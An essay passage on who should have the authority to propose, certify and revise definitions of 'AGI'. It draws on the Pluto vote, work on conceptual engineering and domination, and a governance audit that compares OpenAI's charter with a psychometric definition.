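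A chemist who tests a ring certifies that it is gold, but doesn't decide what ought to count as gold. Similarly, an AI researcher may know exactly how much GPT-6 Astra's score depended on its memory features, but that knowledge gives them no special authority to decide whether "AGI" should refer to learning efficiency or economic output.

Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, considers why anyone should accept a concept that a conceptual engineer recommends. He argues that greater precision generally isn't a good enough reason unless people already want it. Otherwise, the engineer has to look at what the concept does for the people who use it. A definition that scores models out of 100 may therefore persuade someone who compares models for a living but not a trade union.

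Astronomers once voted on what should count as a planet. In 2005 they announced the discovery of Eris, which they then believed was larger than Pluto, so they had to either accept it as a planet or find a reason to exclude both. At the International Astronomical Union's assembly in Prague in August 2006, a committee proposed a definition that would have raised the number of planets to twelve. Members objected, and on the last day they adopted a different one. Under it, a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Only members in the hall could vote, and just 424 did, about 5% of the membership.

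Textbooks and news organisations switched to eight planets soon after the International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote. Some planetary scientists protested at once, and some still call any sufficiently round body a planet. In 2007, New Mexico's House of Representatives declared that Pluto was a planet whenever it passed through the state's skies. Official usage changed quickly, but Landes and Reuter's survey suggests that everyday usage changed only in part.

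Astronomers already accepted the International Astronomical Union as the organisation that names objects in the sky, but AI has no comparable body. The AGI Society has no standing to overrule a company's announcement. The relevant expertise is also divided among psychologists, who know about human intelligence, economists, who know about work, and engineers, who know about the models. Many of those engineers work for the companies whose products they would be judging. Astronomers had no large financial stake in how Pluto was classified, and they agreed about its size and orbit.

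A new association could vote on a definition of "AGI". The vote would probably settle how the association's own journals use the term, which would be useful. But a company or a court would have no particular reason to follow it.

### AI companies

AI companies have a good claim to be heard because they know the most about their systems. They know what data went into training, they can examine a model's internal workings, and they have models that nobody outside has seen. Much of this is relevant to whether a system is AGI. For instance, Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning efficiency, which nobody can judge without knowing what the model was trained on.

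This is a reason for companies to give evidence, but not for them to make the decision. Drug regulators rely heavily on trial data from manufacturers, but they don't let manufacturers approve their own drugs. Companies' financial interest doesn't make their claims about AGI false, but it does make them poor judges, and Aguilera Briones points out that this interest can favor either answer. A company that is raising capital has a reason to say AGI is here or very near, and one that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to say it is far off. The same company can say both to different audiences.

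OpenAI and Microsoft themselves moved away from self-certification. Public reports suggest that OpenAI alone initially decided whether it had achieved AGI. The October 2025 terms required an independent panel to verify any declaration, and the April 2026 terms stopped tying payments to technological milestones.

A company can also give up part of one power while keeping the others. Aguilera Briones compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the versions he examined, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons when it changes the policy. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it keeps a public record of changes and has said it aims to bring in outside reviewers. Outside review would make certification more independent even if Anthropic still wrote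 the thresholds.

### Governments and the public

A definition in a law binds people who never agreed to it, and in a democracy those people should have some say in it. Shields (2021), in *Conceptual Domination*, explains how this fits with respect for expertise. Cell biologists can decide what counts as cell death without asking anyone else. But if voters face a referendum on whether same-sex couples can marry, every voter is equally entitled to argue about what marriage is. Scholars may still debate the concept of marriage among themselves, because they are not deciding anything for the rest of us.

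By this reasoning, researchers who define "AGI" for a benchmark don't need public permission, but a legislature that attaches emergency powers to the word does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the communities that AI affects to help choose its goals. Kitsik's *Epistemic Environmentalism and Autonomy* discusses "participatory conceptual engineering", in which people improve their shared language through rational discussion with broad participation.

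A citizens' assembly on AGI could hear from researchers, companies and care workers, then decide which abilities a law should cover. Its members would be well placed to say whether mass unemployment worries them more than cyberattacks, but not whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can hack into a power station. The assembly would also be slow. OpenAI released a successor to Astra within three months, so a body that took a year to choose a test might find that several models had already passed it.

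Governments also have a stake in which systems the terms cover, for example when a ministry wants to promote a national AI company or buys military systems.

The candidates' claims therefore differ from one power to another:

| | Proposing a meaning | Certifying a system | Revising the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Strong for scientific uses | Strong if they are independent of the developer | Strong for benchmarks, weak for laws |
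| AI companies | Fair, as one voice among several | Weak, though they must supply much of the evidence | Weak once money or legal rights depend on the result |
| Governments | Strong for laws | Fair if they have independent technical staff | Strong if changes are public and not retrospective |
| The public | Strong on what a law is for | Weak | Strong, through elections and consultation |

### The power to enforce a meaning

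A legislature can make courts use its definition. Queloz and Bieber (2021) consider whether it should also try to make everyone else use it, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*. Most conceptual engineers regret having so little control over which concepts people adopt. Queloz and Bieber reply that the amount of control is partly a political choice. Medicine has considerable control over its terms because doctors and insurers use a classification of diseases that the World Health Organization publishes and regularly revises. Law keeps its terms uniform through courts, training and a hierarchy. A society could extend such arrangements to its whole vocabulary, but Queloz and Bieber give two reasons why a liberal democracy shouldn't.

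The liberal reason comes from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought politics should concentrate on stopping the powerful from abusing the weak. Anyone with the power to improve everyone's concepts can also use it to make them worse. Victor Klemperer, who recorded the language of Nazi Germany, described how for twelve years newspapers, broadcasts and school books used "heroism" almost only for military bravery. The regime changed how people understood the word without having to issue a definition, and after the war young people who were sincerely trying to repair their education still thought of heroism that way.

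Queloz and Bieber argue that imposing a concept can control what people conclude as much as imposing a belief does, even though people still draw the conclusion themselves. For example, a government could design a concept of legitimacy around its own features, so that anyone who used the concept would have to conclude that the government was legitimate. A company with the power to impose a concept could likewise define "AGI" around its latest model, so that people who used the term would conclude that the model qualifies.

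A harder objection is that many existing concepts are already oppressive, and that making them difficult to change protects them. Pupils harmed by the concept of "intelligence" could fairly complain that the status quo isn't neutral. Queloz and Bieber reply that people who benefit from the old concepts would probably capture any new power over language, and that even a power used well at first could be abused later. This is a good reply to a plan for central control, but a weak one to someone who wants one harmful usage to end. Queloz and Bieber accept that their reasons can be outweighed.

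Their democratic reason is about consent. Suppose an elected parliament votes on which concepts to adopt, and a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering makes sure that people adopt them. The votes are democratic at first, but the ministry can shape the concepts voters use to judge the government, including their concept of legitimacy. Eventually the voters' consent no longer limits the government's power, because the government has produced that consent.

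Queloz and Bieber accept some control over concepts. Schools teach children the concepts of geometry, and people accept this even though the children have little choice. Queloz and Bieber would allow institutions to control concepts in areas that need it, provided the control stays within those areas, the institution is open about what it is doing, and the people in charge are accountable, for example by being removable.

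A statutory definition of "AGI" can pass these checks fairly easily. It applies only for the purposes of the statute, anyone can read it, and voters can remove the legislators who wrote it. People are still free to call it foolish. The astronomers who voted in Prague had even less power, since they could prescribe a meaning but not punish New Mexico's legislators for ignoring it.

A company that quietly trained a popular chatbot to favour one definition would do much worse. Its influence would reach every kind of conversation, most users wouldn't know about it, and they couldn't vote the company out. Queloz and Bieber designed the argument mainly for states, but they say that powerful private actors can be a threat too.

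### Domination and perverted meanings

The people proposing definitions so far might all be sincere. Shields thinks philosophers assume this too readily, because they imagine that everyone who argues about a concept is trying, as they are, to find the best one. He calls it "conceptual domination" when people use institutions to impose a view of a concept because it serves interests that are unrelated to inquiry or obstruct it.

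One of his examples is the US Justice Department's 2002 memo on torture, which counted physical pain as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. The memo left out a well-known case in which a court had treated waterboarding as torture. Another example is a 2017 bill in Congress against pyramid schemes, which lobbyists for multi-level marketing companies helped to write. The bill required such companies to earn their money from sales to "ultimate users", but it counted the companies' own sellers as ultimate users, so a company with no outside customers could have escaped the definition of a pyramid scheme.

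Shields looks for four signs of domination:

- The reasoning is strikingly poor.
- People use institutional authority to settle the question.
- They avoid defending their view to informed critics.
- They hide the interests behind it.

None of these is conclusive. A bad reasoner may be sincere, and Jay Bybee, who signed the torture memo, insisted that he had acted in good faith. People can also be wrong about their own motives, as Shields says philosophers sometimes are.

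The claims of September 2026 show only some of these signs. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman gave little argument. But their financial interests were obvious, Brockman explained his thinking in a long interview, and neither tried to require anyone else to adopt his usage. "Self-serving" may be a fair description, but "domination" seems too strong. A company that lobbied for a legal definition of "AGI" with an exception that fit its own models would be a much clearer case of domination.

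Careful argument may be the wrong response to a dominator, because it helps them look like a fellow inquirer. Shields suggests that investigating their interests or organising against them may work better, though arguing is still worthwhile if an undecided audience is listening. In later work, Shields advises conceptual engineers to find out, before redesigning a concept, whether powerful speakers regularly try to impose it on others. "AGI" doesn't seem to be used mainly for this purpose, since many researchers use it to ask honest questions, but the advice is still worth following for any definition of the term that a company wants to put into law.

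Good intentions aren't enough to make a revision of meaning legitimate either. Teresa Marques calls politically or morally illegitimate revisions "meaning perversions", and people can bring them about by accident. Shields illustrates Marques's idea with researchers who refine the concept of a conspiracy theory to fight misinformation. The new concept spreads, and a state then uses it to discredit people who question its propaganda.

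A safety definition of "AGI" could be applied unfairly even if it was proposed honestly. Suppose researchers propose a low threshold so that governments will test powerful models early, and a government then applies it only to companies that have criticised that government. The fault lies with the government, which had the power to certify which models met the threshold. An independent certifier with an appeals process would have made this abuse less likely.

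Marques also warns that calling a revision an improvement can beg the question, since people with different values disagree about what counts as an improvement. Her own term, "perversion", has the same problem. Defining AGI by $100 billion in profits looks like a perversion of "intelligence" if the definition is meant to tell the public what intelligence is, but it may be legitimate as a private rule for when one company stops paying another.

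### Paternalism and the freedom to refuse

Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, argues that some conceptual engineering is objectionable because it changes what people notice and infer, for their own good, without consulting them. Similarly, a doctor who wants a patient to have an operation might say that the chance of survival is 99%, because "a 1% chance of dying" might put the patient off. The statement is true and the operation may be a good idea, but the patient could reasonably resent the choice of wording, since the doctor could have recommended the operation openly and given reasons.

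The obvious reply is that people are free to reject a proposed concept. Haslanger published an argument for a new concept of woman, and readers who weren't convinced could keep using the old one. Kitsik agrees that such openly argued proposals are not paternalistic. Nearly all the redesigns of "AGI" are openly argued too, including the psychometric definition and Toner's list of milestones.

The reply works less well for the methods that reformers recommend for changing public usage. Nimtz thinks it may be enough to convince the few people whose usage others follow, and Pinder would also seek out influential users. People who then copy these speakers adopt the new concept without hearing the argument for it. The freedom to refuse a definition also depends on the consequences of refusing. A philosopher loses nothing by rejecting a definition of intelligence, but a job applicant can't reject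 the one behind an employer's test, and a small AI company can't reject the one in the law.

Conceptual engineers might defend themselves by saying that advertisers, accidents and worse people will shape our concepts if they don't. Kitsik doubts that this defence is enough, because engineers could instead explain how concepts affect thinking, suggest a change and let people decide.

Kitsik is more sympathetic when the change protects others. One of her examples is a campaign against using "rape" as a metaphor for a heavy defeat in sports commentary. The campaigners publish arguments, but they also put social pressure on people who never read them. Kitsik thinks this is plausibly justified, because the metaphors encourage beliefs about rape that are clearly false and do serious harm. She finds it harder to justify a campaign that uses institutional pressure to impose Haslanger's gender terms,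 since reasonable people can disagree about whether gender inequality should be the main thing those words bring to mind.

"AGI" is closer to the second case, because informed people disagree about which ability the word should draw attention to. This disagreement is a reason not to spread one definition by stealth, even for the sake of safety. It is a much weaker reason not to ask editors to require a definition with every claim about AGI they print, because readers would then have more information and could make up their own minds.

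### A governance audit

Aguilera Briones turns many of these concerns into questions about a particular definition. Apart from his five scored criteria, he includes a governance audit in which he asks who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from its verdicts, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result or appeal against it, and who can revise it and with what disclosure. He does not score the audit because a definition with a compromised author may still be good.

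He applies the audit to OpenAI's charter and to the psychometric definition, among others:

| | OpenAI's charter | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The company itself | A large group from many institutions, some with ties to AI laboratories or safety organisations |
| Material interest | Financial and contractual, in both arrival and delay | No documented financial or contractual interest, but professional and intellectual ones |
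| Certification | Nobody has the job | The authors, using their own set of tests |
| External verification or appeal | None | None yet |
| Revision | Internal, with no disclosed procedure | The underlying psychological theory is outside the authors' control, but its adaptation to machines is not |

The psychometric definition does better than OpenAI's on authorship, interest and revision. OpenAI could change what it means by "economically valuable work" without telling anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues can't rewrite the theory of human abilities they borrowed, although they can decide how much each ability counts.

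The audit is slightly too hard on them about certification, since outsiders may also do the assessment. But they provide no way to resolve disagreements between assessors. OpenAI's charter has an even bigger gap, because it gives outsiders no way to challenge a declaration of AGI that they think came too early or too late.

Audits also go out of date. OpenAI's contractual interest in the charter's definition shrank when it changed its terms with Microsoft.

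Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that neither build frontier models nor write the definitions used to judge them. The nineteen countries in a Latin American index of AI receive about 1.12% of the world's investment in AI, although they produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output. They tend to import definitions along with the technology. He uses "definitional sovereignty" for an institution's capacity to set or contest such a definition, certify systems against it, and revise it under its own public accountability.

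He doesn't want every country to write its own definition. A country could adopt a foreign standard, employ people who understand it well enough to find its faults, and refuse particular changes. It could also send representatives to the bodies that write standards. Both options cost much less than building a frontier model. A definition written by a domestic ministry is not necessarily sovereign in his sense, because an unaccountable ministry can impose a definition just as a foreign body can.

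One objection is that shared definitions are valuable, especially to small countries, because they let people compare systems and reuse safety tests across borders. Aguilera Briones accepts this and opposes only adopting a standard without the means to question it. A more practical objection is that "AGI" may not be the most important term here. Governments more often regulate "general-purpose" or "high-risk" systems, and a country with few experts might do better to start with those terms. He mentions "high-risk system" himself, and the audit isn't restricted to AGI.

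Someone could also apply Aguilera Briones's audit to him, since he acknowledges that his career would benefit if governments adopted his ideas. He answers that everyone in this dispute has interests, so the fair standard is openness to challenge rather than neutrality. That seems right, and it applies equally to the companies. The complaint against them is that nobody outside can check or overturn their decisions, not that they have interests.

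### Could any authority end the dispute?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested", meaning that competent and well-informed people will go on disagreeing about how to apply them. People use such a concept to praise an achievement that has several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different ways. New circumstances can change what counts as the achievement. Rival users know that others use the word differently, and they defend their own use against those alternatives. They also recognise a common original model of the achievement, which each side claims to follow best. Competition between them plausibly helps to develop the achievement further.

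Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence", and so "general intelligence", meets several of these conditions, but he leaves open whether there is a common exemplar. The human mind is a good candidate. Chen and colleagues, Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues all measure machines against people but disagree about which feature of people matters most, as Gallie would lead us to expect. Competition has arguably helped too, since the ARC tests and the psychometric profile each exposed weaknesses the other would have missed.

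"AGI" fits Gallie's account less well. OpenAI's charter compares machines with human workers, but by the value of their work rather than by what makes a mind intelligent. Many arguments over the term also end once each side says what it means, which shouldn't happen with an essentially contested concept. "AGI" seems to be partly contested in his sense and partly just ambiguous.

A respected authority could remove much of the ambiguity by giving each of the main definitions its own name, provided that journalists used the names, but it could do very little to settle the remaining disagreements. Someone who thinks a mind without lasting memory isn't generally intelligent will not change their view because a committee has voted, and will probably regard the vote as one more opinion.

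Authorities can still settle particular cases. The jury for an art prize chooses a winner every year without ending the argument about what good art is. Likewise, an arbitrator could decide whether a system meets the definition in a contract, and a regulator could decide whether it meets the definition in a law.

Aguilera Briones expects that evidence about what machines can do won't be enough to end the wider dispute either. He is probably right as long as systems satisfy some definitions and fail others. But a system that satisfied all the serious definitions would end most arguments about whether AGI had arrived, and nobody would need special authority to declare that it had. The main holdouts would be people like Feser, who don't accept performance as proof.
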